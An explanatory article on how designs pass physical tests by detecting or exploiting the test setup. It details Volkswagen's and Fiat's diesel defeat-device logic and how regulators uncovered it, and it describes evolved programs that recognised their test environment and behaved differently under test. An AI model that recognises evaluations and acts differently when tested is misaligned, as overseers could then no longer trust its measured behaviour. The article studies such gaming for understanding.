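# Designs that pass physical tests by detecting or exploiting the test setup

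## How can a design pass a physical test and fail in use?

In a physical test, a laboratory runs a real object under set conditions, measures something about it, and compares the result with a pass mark. Regulators use such tests to decide whether a car or a washing machine may go on sale, and engineers use them to choose between prototypes. The result stands in for years of ordinary use that nobody has time to observe, and it usually does so fairly well. Some designs, though, consistently do well in the laboratory and badly nearly everywhere else. For example, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests, and an electronic circuit produced by an automatic search worked less well on a second, nominally identical chip than on the one it had been tested on.

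### A test is a small sample

Approval bodies test a few vehicles as representatives of a "type" because testing every vehicle is impractical, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *European Community Whole Vehicle Type Approval (ECWVTA)*. In the United States, manufacturers test their own vehicles, usually pre-production prototypes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirms about 15 to 20% of the results in its own laboratory, according to the official guide *How Vehicles Are Tested*.

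A test also covers only a small sample of the conditions a product meets over its life. In an emissions test, a car drives on a chassis dynamometer, which EPA's *Technical Capabilities of the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory (NVFEL)* describes as one or two large rollers connected to an electric motor. The car stays in place while its wheels turn, and the rollers imitate the speed and resistance of a road. The driver follows a test cycle, which is a fixed schedule of speed against time, while analysers measure the exhaust. The American city cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds (about half an hour) and covers 17.77 km at an average of about 34 km/h, according to *How They Did It*, an analysis of engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues.

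Some test conditions are sampled directly from real use. To build the WLTC, a worldwide test cycle for light-duty vehicles, engineers collected about 765,000 km of driving data from several regions. They picked short trips from the pooled data and joined them into a schedule as representative of that data as they could make it (*Development of the World-wide harmonized Light duty Test Cycle (WLTC)*, 2015).

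A little notation helps from here on. Let $q(x,c)$ be how well design $x$ performs under condition $c$, with higher numbers better. "Condition" has a broad meaning here: it covers temperature, speed and load, but also what the object stands on and which instruments hang off it. The test uses a small set of conditions $T$. Deployment, meaning the conditions of real use, covers a much larger set $D$. The test score and the real quality are then two averages of the same function:

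$$M(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c \in T} q(x,c), \qquad G(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\,[\,q(x,c)\,]$$

The second formula averages over $D$, giving common conditions more weight than rare ones. The difference $\xi(x) = M(x) - G(x)$ is the gap between score and quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses nearly the same set-up for statistical models, where $M$ is the average over a training sample and $G$ is the expected result on new data.

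A gap does little harm if it is about the same for every design. Electric cars go further in the laboratory than on the road, and regulators correct for this. EPA's *Fuel Economy and EV Range Testing* explains that they most commonly multiply the laboratory range by 0.7, so 200 miles in the laboratory becomes 140 on the label. Applying the same factor to every car doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't help with a car whose gap is far larger than its competitors'. Trouble comes from designs with a high $M(x)$ and a low $G(x)$ when they are compared with designs whose two averages roughly agree.

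### Three routes, shown on a heater

Take an invented example. A gas heater must turn at least 85% of its fuel's energy into useful warmth, and a laboratory certifies it in a room at a steady 20 °C. Homes range from 5 °C to 25 °C. Four heaters apply, with these efficiencies in per cent:

| Heater | Laboratory, 20 °C | Home, 5 °C | Home, 10 °C | Home, 15 °C | Home, 20 °C | Home, 25 °C | Home average |
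|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 86 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 86 | 87 | 85 |
| Switching | 90 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Bench-warmed | 90 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Narrow | 90 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 90 | 55 | 60 |

The switching heater has two modes, an efficient one and a fast, inefficient one that customers prefer. It enters the efficient mode only after its thermostat has read exactly 20.0 °C for ten minutes, which happens in a climate-controlled laboratory but almost never in a house. This is an example of *detecting the test*, in which a design switches its behaviour in response to a cue, meaning any signal it can respond to that differs between the test and deployment. The cue need not be related to heating, and the hum of a particular fan would work as well.

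The bench-warmed heater has only one mode, which performs poorly. But some heat from the laboratory's warm bench leaks into the heater's air stream, where it raises the reading at the outlet thermometer and is counted as the heater's output. The test setup is everything present when a laboratory tests a design (specimen, equipment, instruments, surroundings and procedure). A design is *exploiting the test setup* when something in the setup that is absent in deployment supplies part of the function or of the reading. Here the bench supplies 30 of the 90 points.

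The narrow heater's burner and fan suit a room at 20 °C and very little else. This is *overfitting to the test*, in which a design behaves the same way everywhere but performs well only under the demands the test makes. Because the heater has no switch and gets no help from the bench, it performs just as well in a living room at 20 °C as it did in the laboratory, unlike the switching heater and the bench-warmed one.

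Overfitting requires only that $T$ be a small part of $D$. The laboratory conditions also occur in homes, but the test covers too few of the conditions found there. Detecting and exploiting the test setup both require $T$ to have some feature that is missing in homes. The switching heater uses that feature only as a signal, while the bench-warmed heater gets part of its heat from it.

European regulators and researchers have classified these designs differently. ANTICSS, an EU-funded project on household appliances that Graulich, Rüdenauer and colleagues describe in *Circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling regulation and standards*, defines "circumvention" to include automatic detection, special instructions that only test laboratories receive, and settings that lapse shortly after the product enters service. It uses "jeopardy effects" for products that benefit from loopholes in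 a standard without quite circumventing it, and treats standards that are merely unrepresentative of real life as a separate problem. These categories help an authority decide whether a manufacturer has broken a rule, while the division into detecting, exploiting and overfitting concerns only the mechanism, not blame. Real designs do not always fit neatly into one of those three groups.

### Why nobody has to intend it

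A cheating engineer may have designed the switching heater, but an optimiser could also produce it without anyone intending to cheat. An optimiser is any process, human or automatic, that keeps the designs with the best scores. A team that builds forty prototypes and develops the best three is an optimiser, and so is a computer program that does the same with forty thousand. The optimiser uses only the scores in the laboratory column of the table. Three heaters tie at 90 in that column and the only good heater of the four comes last, so the optimiser discards it.

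The general point is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Since $M = G + \xi$, a high score $M$ can come from high quality $G$, a large gap $\xi$, or some of each. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that selecting on $M$ therefore also selects for $\xi$, and that this happens with any inexact measure. It happens even when no one is working against the measure. They treat the case in which another party, with its own aims, does so as a separate variant.

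The damage this does depends on how the gaps are distributed. Suppose that quality and gap are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, and that the gap has a quarter of the variance of quality. A formula in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) then implies that when the pass mark $m$ is high, the expected quality of passing designs is about $0.8\,m$. About a fifth of their apparent quality is illusory, but a stricter test still selects better designs.

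The outcome is worse when the gaps between score and quality have a "heavy tail", meaning that very large gaps are rare but still common enough to matter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that score and quality can then become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so that pushing the score higher makes the product worse. They also derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.9 over all designs, keeping fewer than about the top half may backfire. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

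That rule assumes that the gap is unrelated to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead construct a case in which large gaps tend to occur in poor designs. In that case, the expected quality of the designs that pass falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, as the pass mark rises. Their case is mathematical, but something like it is plausible for physical products, because improving real quality usually means sacrificing something else. Contag and colleagues note, for example, that emission control in a diesel engine can reduce performance or efficiency. A design that gets its score without real quality doesn't have to make that sacrifice.

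Whether the gaps in physical tests have heavy tails is an open question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring real tails as future work. Loopholes do look heavy-tailed, though, since most heaters would gain nothing from a warm bench while a rare one would gain 30 points.

The clearest evidence that a design can exploit a test without anyone intending it comes from evolutionary search. The algorithm starts with a population of candidate designs, varies and recombines them at random, scores each one, and keeps the better-scoring ones as parents for the next generation. A formula called the fitness function turns each measurement into a score, but nothing in the algorithm represents the score's purpose. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected first-hand accounts from researchers who had run such searches. They observe that exploiting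 a loophole in the score is often simpler than achieving what the experimenter wanted. Their examples come mostly from software, where the test setup is itself a program, but they include all three routes.

Charles Ofria's experiment with self-copying computer programs produced a case of detection. Ofria wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Each time a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The rates stayed flat for a while, then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying whenever they received those inputs. These programs passed the test and copied quickly outside it. Nobody had written this behavior into them. It evolved because the system deleted mutants that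 copied faster in the test but kept those that copied faster only outside it.

In one simulation, soft robots evolved to exploit the test setup. To save computing time, the simulator used coarser time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and their lowest parts sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected the error by pushing them upward, which gave the robots energy to move that a real floor would not provide.

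For overfitting the nearest example is a set of simulated creatures that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. The experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation. Networks evolved that ignored the food altogether and reversed whatever had last brought a reward, a policy that is perfect for that order of presentation and useless for any other. (One could argue that the order did part of the work, which would make this a case of exploiting.)

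Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often designs exploit their tests. It does show that blind variation and selection by score are enough to produce such designs.

### Why standard tests stay fixed and public

Standard tests mostly stay the same, even though constant inputs can give a test away, as they did in Ofria's. There are good reasons for this. A laboratory that repeats a test next month should get very nearly the same result (repeatability), and so should a different laboratory (reproducibility). A fixed test also gives a manufacturer that fails little reason to complain that its rival had an easier one. Graulich and colleagues describe the fixed conditions used for household appliances: a standardised dust for vacuum cleaners, standard loads of laundry, a standard video for televisions, and refrigerators whose doors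 stay shut throughout. In EPA's vehicle laboratory, the standard cycles mean that "all the cars are driving the exact same way".

Fairness is also why the test conditions are public. Contag and colleagues write that standardised, public conditions let an independent party carry out the test transparently. Rule-makers also know that realism matters. *GTR No 15* (2021), a United Nations regulation on vehicle tests, calls for procedures that represent real driving as much as possible, so that performance at certification and in real life is comparable. But a realistic test has to include varied conditions, which make its results harder to repeat.

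Repeating a test under identical conditions makes the estimate of $M(x)$ more precise but does not bring $M(x)$ closer to $G(x)$. For example, measuring the bench-warmed heater a thousand times would only make a laboratory more certain of the 90.

Fixed test conditions also make it easier for a design to pass without merit. The design can recognize the test because the temperature is steadier than in any home. It can draw extra heat from a bench that is warm in the same way at every test, or it can be tuned to the single test temperature. Graulich and colleagues similarly conclude that the more specific the conditions in an appliance standard, the greater the risk that products detect them or that manufacturers use the loopholes.

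Fixed test conditions are a more general problem than public ones. Ofria's programs had no documentation to read, but they could detect the test from its constant inputs. Publishing the conditions helps human designers, who can prepare for the test before they build a prototype. Contag and colleagues report that the car industry calls altering a car's behaviour during the known test cycle "cycle beating". EPA's *Dynamometer Drive Schedules* provides second-by-second speed traces, including the one for the Federal Test Procedure, as text files that anyone can download.

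## How does a car recognise an emissions test?

A diesel car can detect an emissions test with sensors it already has. Its engine control unit, the computer that runs the engine, reads the car's speed, the accelerator position, the air pressure and several temperatures to set the fuel injection. Because standard tests use fixed conditions, the computer can also use these readings to check whether the car could be in a test. Carmakers have had a motive to do this, because nearly every way of cleaning a diesel's exhaust uses more fuel, increases wear or makes the car less convenient.

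### What clean exhaust costs

A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel sprayed into it. Under these conditions, nitrogen and oxygen from the air also combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health. Cockerill (2026) explained in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, an English High Court judgment on diesel cars, that hot combustion with plenty of oxygen leaves little soot but a lot of NOx, and cooler combustion with less oxygen does the reverse.

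Exhaust gas recirculation makes this trade-off by feeding some of the exhaust, which contains little oxygen, back into the engine's intake through a valve. This cools combustion and reduces NOx, but the engine makes more soot and uses more fuel. Soot and sticky deposits also build up in the recirculation system, and a valve that jams open can make the engine jerk or stall.

A particulate filter in the exhaust catches the soot. According to Contag and colleagues, the filter needs cleaning about every 500 km, in a burn-off that lasts 10 to 15 minutes and requires very hot exhaust. Town driving rarely produces such heat, so the control unit has to raise the temperature, which takes extra fuel. More recirculation means more soot and therefore more frequent burn-offs, and each burn-off releases a burst of NOx, as Waksman (2020) set out in an earlier English judgment, *The VW NOx Emissions Group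 Litigation*. The bursts barely change a car's average emissions, because burn-offs are rare. The filter also wears out. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's would last only 50,000 miles under normal load, while the standard the company had to meet was 120,000.

Some cars also have a NOx trap, a catalyst that stores NOx for 30 to 300 seconds and then needs purging. To purge it, the engine runs on a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds. This wastes fuel and makes soot, and Cockerill adds that it dilutes the engine oil, which may need changing more often.

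The most effective device injects a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. The urea turns into ammonia, which reacts with NOx over a catalyst, and a hot catalyst with enough ammonia on it can remove more than 90% of the NOx. But the urea tank runs empty. Manufacturers did not want customers to have to refill it between services, and Cockerill lists three ways to avoid that: a larger tank, less NOx from the engine in the first place, or less urea per kilometre. The last needs no extra hardware and no extra recirculation, though more NOx leaves the tailpipe. (Whether the manufacturers in that case limited the urea for this reason was in dispute.)

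A test of twenty or thirty minutes doesn't reveal a worn-out filter or an empty urea tank. A car that runs its emission controls at full strength only during the test gets the certificate and avoids most of the filter wear and urea use.

### Ruling a test out

A "defeat device" is, roughly, a design element that weakens emission control in normal use, though the term's legal meaning is contested. Contag and colleagues, who analysed the software in Volkswagen and Fiat diesels, divide such a device into two parts. The *monitor* checks whether current conditions rule out a test. If they do, the *modifier* changes how the engine runs.

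General Motors built a very simple version into its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories at the time tested cars with the air conditioning off, so a car with it on could not be in a test. Whenever the driver turned it on, the control system made the fuel-air mixture richer. This dealt with a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the legal limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

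This monitor was a poor test detector. On any cool day, thousands of drivers left the air conditioning off, and their cars ran exactly as they would have in a laboratory. This did General Motors little harm, because it only made some cars run clean on some days. Running the dirty setting during an official test, however, could have lost the company its approval. Contag and colleagues express this as a requirement that the monitor's error be one-sided, meaning that it can mistake ordinary driving for a test but not the reverse.

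The driving that the monitor treats as a possible test has to include every official test the car might face, with some margin for drivers who follow the speed trace imperfectly. It may also include a good deal of ordinary driving, but each addition increases fuel use and wear, which the manufacturer wants to limit. The practical approach is therefore to start in the clean setting and leave it only when something happens that could not happen in a test, as the Volkswagen and Fiat devices do.

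### Volkswagen's acoustic condition

Bosch, which makes the control unit, calls Volkswagen's monitor the "customer-specific acoustic condition" in its documents. Contag and colleagues think, based on the name and the earliest uses, that the monitor was first meant to alter fuel injection. It outputs a single signal, which is 1 if the car may be in a test and 0 if it is in ordinary driving.

The signal can become 1 only while the engine is starting. In one version of the software, the coolant, fuel and oil must also be between −50 and 140 °C, and the air pressure must be at least 795 hPa, roughly the pressure at 2,000 metres above sea level. Almost every start meets these conditions, so almost every trip begins in test mode.

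Four conditions can end test mode, and any one of them is enough:

- A set time has passed since the driver first pressed the accelerator beyond a certain point.
- The engine has turned more than a set number of times.
- An inhibit signal is on, which in practice never happens.
- The car's distance over time has departed from every test cycle on file.

The last condition is the most sophisticated, and the only one that uses the shape of a test cycle. The earliest software in which Contag and colleagues found it dates from May 2007. Before then, the monitor had only the other three conditions.

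To check the distance, the software keeps a number of bands. Each band $i$ consists of two curves, a lower limit $L_i(t)$ and an upper limit $U_i(t)$, for the distance a car should have covered after $t$ seconds. The clock starts when the car first exceeds a set speed, such as 9.5 km/h. The limits leave some room on either side of a cycle because no driver follows a speed trace perfectly. If the actual distance $d(t)$ ever falls outside a band, the software sets a one-bit memory, or latch, for that band, and the latch stays set. The car counts as off the test when all the latches are set. In symbols, the condition at time $t$ is

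$$\text{for every band } i \text{ there is a time } s_i \le t \text{ with } d(s_i) < L_i(s_i) \ \text{ or } \ d(s_i) > U_i(s_i).$$

The times $s_i$ can differ from band to band, so a car switches to road mode once it has left each band at least once, even if it was never outside all of them at the same moment. It then stays in road mode for the rest of the trip, because the signal can return to 1 only during an engine start.

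Bosch's documents show no bands in 2005 and 2006, five from May 2007 and seven in early 2009. Some later software has ten, including a version for the Volkswagen Passat from December 2014. Certain bands end shortly before their test cycle does, which lets the car leave test mode early. Contag and colleagues suggest that the measurement would probably no longer pick up the difference by then.

### A car at 600 seconds

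The example version below has five bands, with limits invented for illustration. Only the first limit is based on an actual test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which the EU used for the cars in question. The NEDC opens with four identical rounds of city driving, each about 1 km long and lasting 195 seconds, so a car in that test has covered about 3 km after 600 seconds.

| Band (illustrative) | Lower limit at 600 s | Upper limit at 600 s |
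|---|---|---|
| A, slow city cycle | 2.5 km | 3.5 km |
| B | 4.0 km | 5.0 km |
| C | 5.5 km | 6.5 km |
| D | 8.0 km | 9.5 km |
| E, fast road cycle | 12.0 km | 14.0 km |

If a driver joins a motorway at once and averages 100 km/h, the car covers 16.7 km in 600 seconds, which is above the upper limit of every band, including the 14.0 km of band E. The car probably leaves the slower bands within the first minute or two, and their latches stay set. All five latches are set by 600 seconds at the latest, so the signal drops to 0 and the car switches to its road settings.

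Now suppose the car has covered 6.0 km instead. This distance is above bands A and B, below D and E, and inside C. If the car has stayed inside band C the whole time, one latch is still open and the car remains in test mode, although the driver may be crossing a town.

A third car started briskly, exceeded band B's upper limit at 200 seconds, and then got stuck in traffic. It has now covered 4.5 km, which is back inside band B. But the latch for band B has been set since the car exceeded the limit, and 4.5 km is outside the other four bands, so the car counts as off the test. A car in a real test would not have left the band.

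### The steering check

A car leaves test mode only when every latch is set, so each additional band makes leaving harder. A new band protects the manufacturer against one more kind of test, but it also adds some ordinary driving to the set $S$, and a wide band adds a lot. In the Passat software with ten bands, the ninth is so wide that it matches ten known test cycles, including the NEDC, a Californian cycle and three versions of the worldwide cycle.

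The same software offsets this by also checking the steering wheel, which a driver on a chassis dynamometer has no reason to turn. If the wheel is more than 20° from straight ahead for over a second, the software sets the latches for bands 8, 9 and 10, whatever distance the car has covered. Bands 1 to 7 are narrower and still depend on distance alone. A sharp bend therefore removes bands 8 to 10 but does not by itself take the car out of test mode.

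Contag and colleagues found the steering check in four pieces of Passat software, apparently all released on 3 December 2014. Software for the Audi A4 and A6 from the same month didn't have the check. By then, California's regulator was investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

*Volkswagen Updated Emissions Cheat in 2014, Hid It From EPA and CARB* (The Truth About Cars, 2016) describes an American indictment alleging that a 2014 software update used the steering angle to detect tests more accurately. Volkswagen told customers that the update would fix the faults behind their warranty claims. One purpose given in the indictment was to reduce stress on the emission controls. The article takes this to mean that cars would spend less time in the compliant mode, as one would expect if the steering check makes $S$ smaller.

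### What changes when the signal drops to 0

The acoustic condition affects the engine only through other parts of the software, which read the signal and use it to choose between two sets of numbers. In Bosch's documents from 2005, only one or two subsystems refer to it, fuel injection in every case. By 2009 there were nine, including those that manage air flow and the particulate filter.

The signal affects the small pilot fuel injections that come before the main one. In test mode the software corrects their quantity by a fixed amount, and in road mode by an amount that depends on engine speed.

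The signal affects exhaust gas recirculation less directly. It selects a row in a table, which leads to a different correction of the target for fresh air entering the engine. Cockerill explains that in Volkswagen's EA189, the engine at the centre of the scandal, the software moves the recirculation valve until the measured fresh air matches this target. A higher target means less recirculated exhaust, so the car produces more NOx and less soot, and the filter fills more slowly.

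Cars with urea injection can also use the test-detection signal to control the urea dose. Felix Domke, a co-author of the Contag paper, had earlier extracted and read the software of a control unit similar to the one in his own Volkswagen Sharan. He also logged data from the car on a dynamometer. In *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015), he reports that the urea dose was in an acceptable range while the car followed the NEDC and that dosing stopped as soon as it left the cycle. He warns against reading too much into this, because road mode does inject urea in some conditions and he thought the catalyst may have been too cool for it in his run. He could show that the two modes calculate the dose differently and that the test detection switches between them.

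The combined effect was large in some models. Contag and colleagues cite a figure of up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

### The Fiat 500X and its timer

Fiat's 500X, a small diesel SUV, had a control unit from the same Bosch family. Contag and colleagues looked for the acoustic condition and its bands in the 500X software and found neither. They found two separate schedules for purging the NOx trap. The Bosch document labels one "homologation" (official approval of a vehicle) and the other "real driving". The schedules have similar logic, but the manufacturer can set entirely different values for each.

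The homologation schedule can start a purge only in the first 1,600 seconds (26 minutes and 40 seconds) after the engine starts, and only while the car has used no more than 1.3 litres of fuel on that trip. A further setting limits these purges to one every five minutes. After 1,600 seconds, only the real-driving schedule can start a purge, and purges become less frequent. Purging less often saves fuel and spares the particulate filter, but a full trap can't store any more NOx.

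The European test, the NEDC, fits within both limits. It lasts 1,180 seconds, well under the 1,600-second limit, and covers 11 km. To reach the 1.3-litre fuel limit over that distance, a car would have to burn nearly 12 litres per 100 km, about twice the expected consumption of a small diesel.

Volkswagen's software compares a trip with particular test cycles, which Contag and colleagues call active detection. Fiat's software relies on tests being short, which they call passive detection. This is still a way of detecting the test, though a cruder one, because running time distinguishes a test from most long drives. It errs in one direction, by treating short drives as tests. Someone who drives fifteen minutes to work never leaves the homologation schedule, while someone on a two-hour motorway trip spends more than three quarters of it on the other schedule.

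Contag and colleagues conclude from the block diagram in the Bosch document that the time limit, the fuel limit and several other conditions must all hold before the homologation schedule can act. But the explanatory text beside the diagram reads as if any one of four conditions, such as a suitable engine temperature, were enough. If so, the clean schedule could continue past 1,600 seconds. The diagram is probably the better guide, since it is the formal specification. Contag and colleagues report that their main findings on the 500X agree with measurements by the German vehicle authority.

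In a press release of 2 February 2016, Fiat Chrysler said its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test or to run emission controls only during one, and that they met the limits in the only test cycle European law prescribed. A week later, the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe accused the company of exceeding the limits with the 500X. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged any defeat device when Contag and colleagues published their paper in 2017.

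Taken literally, the denial is compatible with a timer, because a timer does not detect laboratory conditions and the clean schedule also runs on the road for the first 1,600 seconds of every trip. The denial is harder to reconcile with the label "homologation", or with a time limit long enough to cover the official test.

### Windows around the test

A monitor can work without a stored cycle or a timer. In a statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, Domke described an engine that ran clean only when its load and speed were within certain ranges, the temperature was close to that of the NEDC, and the air pressure was high enough to rule out altitudes above about 850 metres. Outside these conditions, its emissions were markedly worse.

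Unlike Volkswagen's bands, such windows don't depend on the earlier part of the trip. Ordinary driving could in principle fall inside them at any moment, and the car would then run clean. Domke reported that this almost never happened in longer observations on the road. Normal acceleration was enough to leave the windows, even when the driver was deliberately gentle.

This case lies between detecting the test and overfitting to it. One can describe the engine as switching modes when conditions stop resembling the test, or as having a single set of emission controls that works only under test-like conditions. The air pressure limit suggests mode switching if the engine doesn't need the limit, but determining whether it does requires knowledge of the hardware as well as the software.

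### Who wrote the code and who set the values

Cockerill describes two layers in an engine control unit's software. The software proper defines the calculations, and the calibration supplies the numbers that go into them. There are tens of thousands of these numbers, and changing them adapts the same control unit to different cars.

As far as Contag and colleagues could tell, Bosch wrote the first layer and the carmakers set the second. All the code they analysed appears in documents that carry a Bosch copyright notice and name the carmaker as the intended customer, and they found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of it. They see strong evidence that Bosch created both devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat then enabled them.

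Whether the acoustic condition can detect a test depends on the calibration, because the code only compares a distance with curves that the calibration supplies. A carmaker can disable a band by giving it limits that no trip can satisfy, so that its latch is set immediately. Software for the Volkswagen Amarok from April 2013 contains the detection logic with its bands disabled in this way. Amarok software from the following month has the same logic, but its bands match the European test, so only this later version can recognise a test cycle.

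Contag and colleagues got the Bosch documents from websites for car tuners, so they cannot be completely certain that the documents are authentic. They did confirm that key parts, including the acoustic condition, match the code in real control units, and much of the software they examined came from Volkswagen's own repair portal.

Second, documents with a Bosch copyright don't show who had the idea. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* names another participant, the engineering firm IAV, which agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million. According to the department, IAV and its co-conspirator worked together to design, test and implement software for cheating the American tests. The two accounts are compatible if one company specified functions that another programmed, but neither source establishes how the companies divided the work.

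### Ten years later

Domke went on to reverse-engineer the software of dozens of engine control units. He and Karsten Burger, who works as an expert for the courts, summarise what he learned in *10 years of Dieselgate*, a talk that the Chaos Computer Club's programme (2025) lists for 29 December 2025. They report that the "interesting logic" Domke found ended up, more often than not, as what they call a "court-approved" defeat device. This proportion covers only logic that a specialist already found suspicious, so it does not show what share of all diesel cars have a defeat device.

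English judges have also examined such software from other manufacturers. In July 2026 the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) summary reported adverse findings on a coolant-temperature setting in some Mercedes cars and an injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. The court rejected most of the other allegations. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm acting for the car owners, says both recognised the test cycle as Volkswagen's software did. But it concedes that the judge was not persuaded that the Mercedes device changed NOx in the particular car the experts tested, so a modifier's effect on the exhaust can be hard to prove even when its monitor is easy to see in the code.

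## How were the cheating cars found out?

Researchers from West Virginia University drove Volkswagen diesels on Californian roads and measured far more NOx than the same cars emitted in the laboratory, but their measurements couldn't explain the gap. California's regulator pressed the company for an explanation and altered its laboratory tests, and the results tied the gap to the test procedure. Volkswagen admitted to a defeat device in September 2015. Outsiders published analyses of the software only after that, showing how the device worked.

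### Measuring exhaust on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the road study because European diesels had done badly outside the laboratory and it wanted to know how diesels certified to American limits would do. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars on certain road routes exceeded EU NOx limits by an average factor of 4 to 7. The ICCT awarded the West Virginia team about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

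*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) calls the three cars tested only A, B and C. Insurance Journal's *How Regulators Caught Volkswagen’s Diesel Deception* (2015) identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. The Jetta had a NOx trap, and the other two used urea injection. The team checked all three for stored fault codes and found none.

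The team used a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS), which is a small exhaust laboratory that travels in the car. A pipe leads the exhaust from the tailpipe past a flow meter, while analysers measure how much of it is NOx. The emissions per kilometre are then

$$e = \frac{1}{L}\int_0^{\tau} \rho\, c(t)\, \dot V(t)\, dt,$$

where $c(t)$ is the share of NOx in the exhaust at time $t$, $\dot V(t)$ is the volume of exhaust per second, $\rho$ is the density of NOx, $\tau$ is the length of the trip in seconds and $L$ is its length in kilometres.

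The cars drove five set routes: a Los Angeles motorway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbs from 300 to 1,320 metres. Daniel Carder, one of the team's leaders, told LAist that one reason for driving in Los Angeles was that engineers had based one of the standard test cycles partly on its freeways. Two of the cars also went through the official city cycle, FTP-75, on a dynamometer at the regulator's laboratory in El Monte. The NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 g/km.

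| | Jetta (A) | Passat (B) | BMW X5 (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamometer, FTP-75 | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 0.016 g/km, under 40% of the limit | not tested there |
| Road, five routes | 15 to 35 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit | at or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

Per kilometre, then, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as on the rollers.

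Carder at first suspected that his own team had made a mistake. But when the portable equipment and the laboratory's instruments measured the Passat at the same time on the dynamometer, their NOx totals for the city cycle agreed to within about 10%. The portable equipment also missed the tops of some spikes, so it was more likely to read low than high.

Other ordinary causes were also too small to explain the extra NOx on the road. With test instruments and two people aboard, the Jetta weighed about 9% more than the weight set for its certification test. Its NOx rose by 19 to 90% while the particulate filter was burning off soot. Cold engines don't explain the extra NOx either, because the road tests began with warm engines and the official cycle includes a cold start.

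The BMW drove the same five routes and met the limit on four of them, so a diesel could meet the limit in Californian traffic. This doesn't prove that the Volkswagens were cheating, because the BMW had a different engine and the Volkswagens may simply have had a worse emission system.

The Passat also drove nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, and its emissions averaged six times the limit. They were below the limit on flat stretches with cruise control set at 120 km/h. An engineer who didn't know about the software could reasonably have concluded that the car's urea system worked only when the driving was easy.

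Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they tested. Later that year, ICCT (2014) combined their data with European measurements, for a total of 15 cars and 97 trips. Testing more cars can show how common high emissions on the road are, but not whether anyone intended them.

### A failed recall and an altered test

The El Monte laboratory belongs to the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator. The Qatar Tribune reported that CARB's Alberto Ayala pressed Volkswagen for well over a year to explain why its cars polluted so much more in ordinary driving than in the laboratory.

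In late 2014 Volkswagen recalled about 500,000 American cars to reprogram their control units. CARB tested some of the reprogrammed cars in May 2015. The ICCT's John German told the Ann Arbor Observer that their emissions had improved but were still high. This showed that the repair had not worked, but it did not prove cheating, because honest manufacturers' repairs sometimes fail too.

Volkswagen kept offering technical reasons for the problem. CARB's spokesman, Stanley Young, told Good Morning America that the company blamed one thing or another "in meeting after meeting". CARB's technicians would then try to fix the problem themselves in the laboratory and get the same result. As late as 5 August 2015, a Volkswagen manager named Schmidt gave Ayala a binder of technical information that was supposed to solve the problem.

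A road trip differs from an official test in weather, hills, traffic and the driver's habits, and a manufacturer can blame any of these for high NOx emissions. In the laboratory, a regulator can run the car on a dynamometer and change only the driving schedule, keeping the car, the instruments and the air temperature the same. If NOx then rises sharply on a schedule no more demanding than the official one, the weather and the hills can't be the cause.

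Driving Line, a motoring site, reports that CARB got Jettas and Passats on the dynamometer to behave as if they were on the open road. It adds that the cars emitted less when cold than when warm. Cars normally emit more when cold, because a cold catalyst removes little pollution. In the official cycle, for example, the Passat's NOx fell by 92% between the cold first phase and the second.

Software that starts each trip in test mode would explain the oddity. The car would switch off its clean settings some minutes into an unfamiliar driving schedule, at about the time the catalyst became hot enough to work. This may not fit every car, though. The emissions news site DieselNet, summarising the American criminal case, describes a 2014 software revision that started the car in road mode and switched to test mode when it detected a test.

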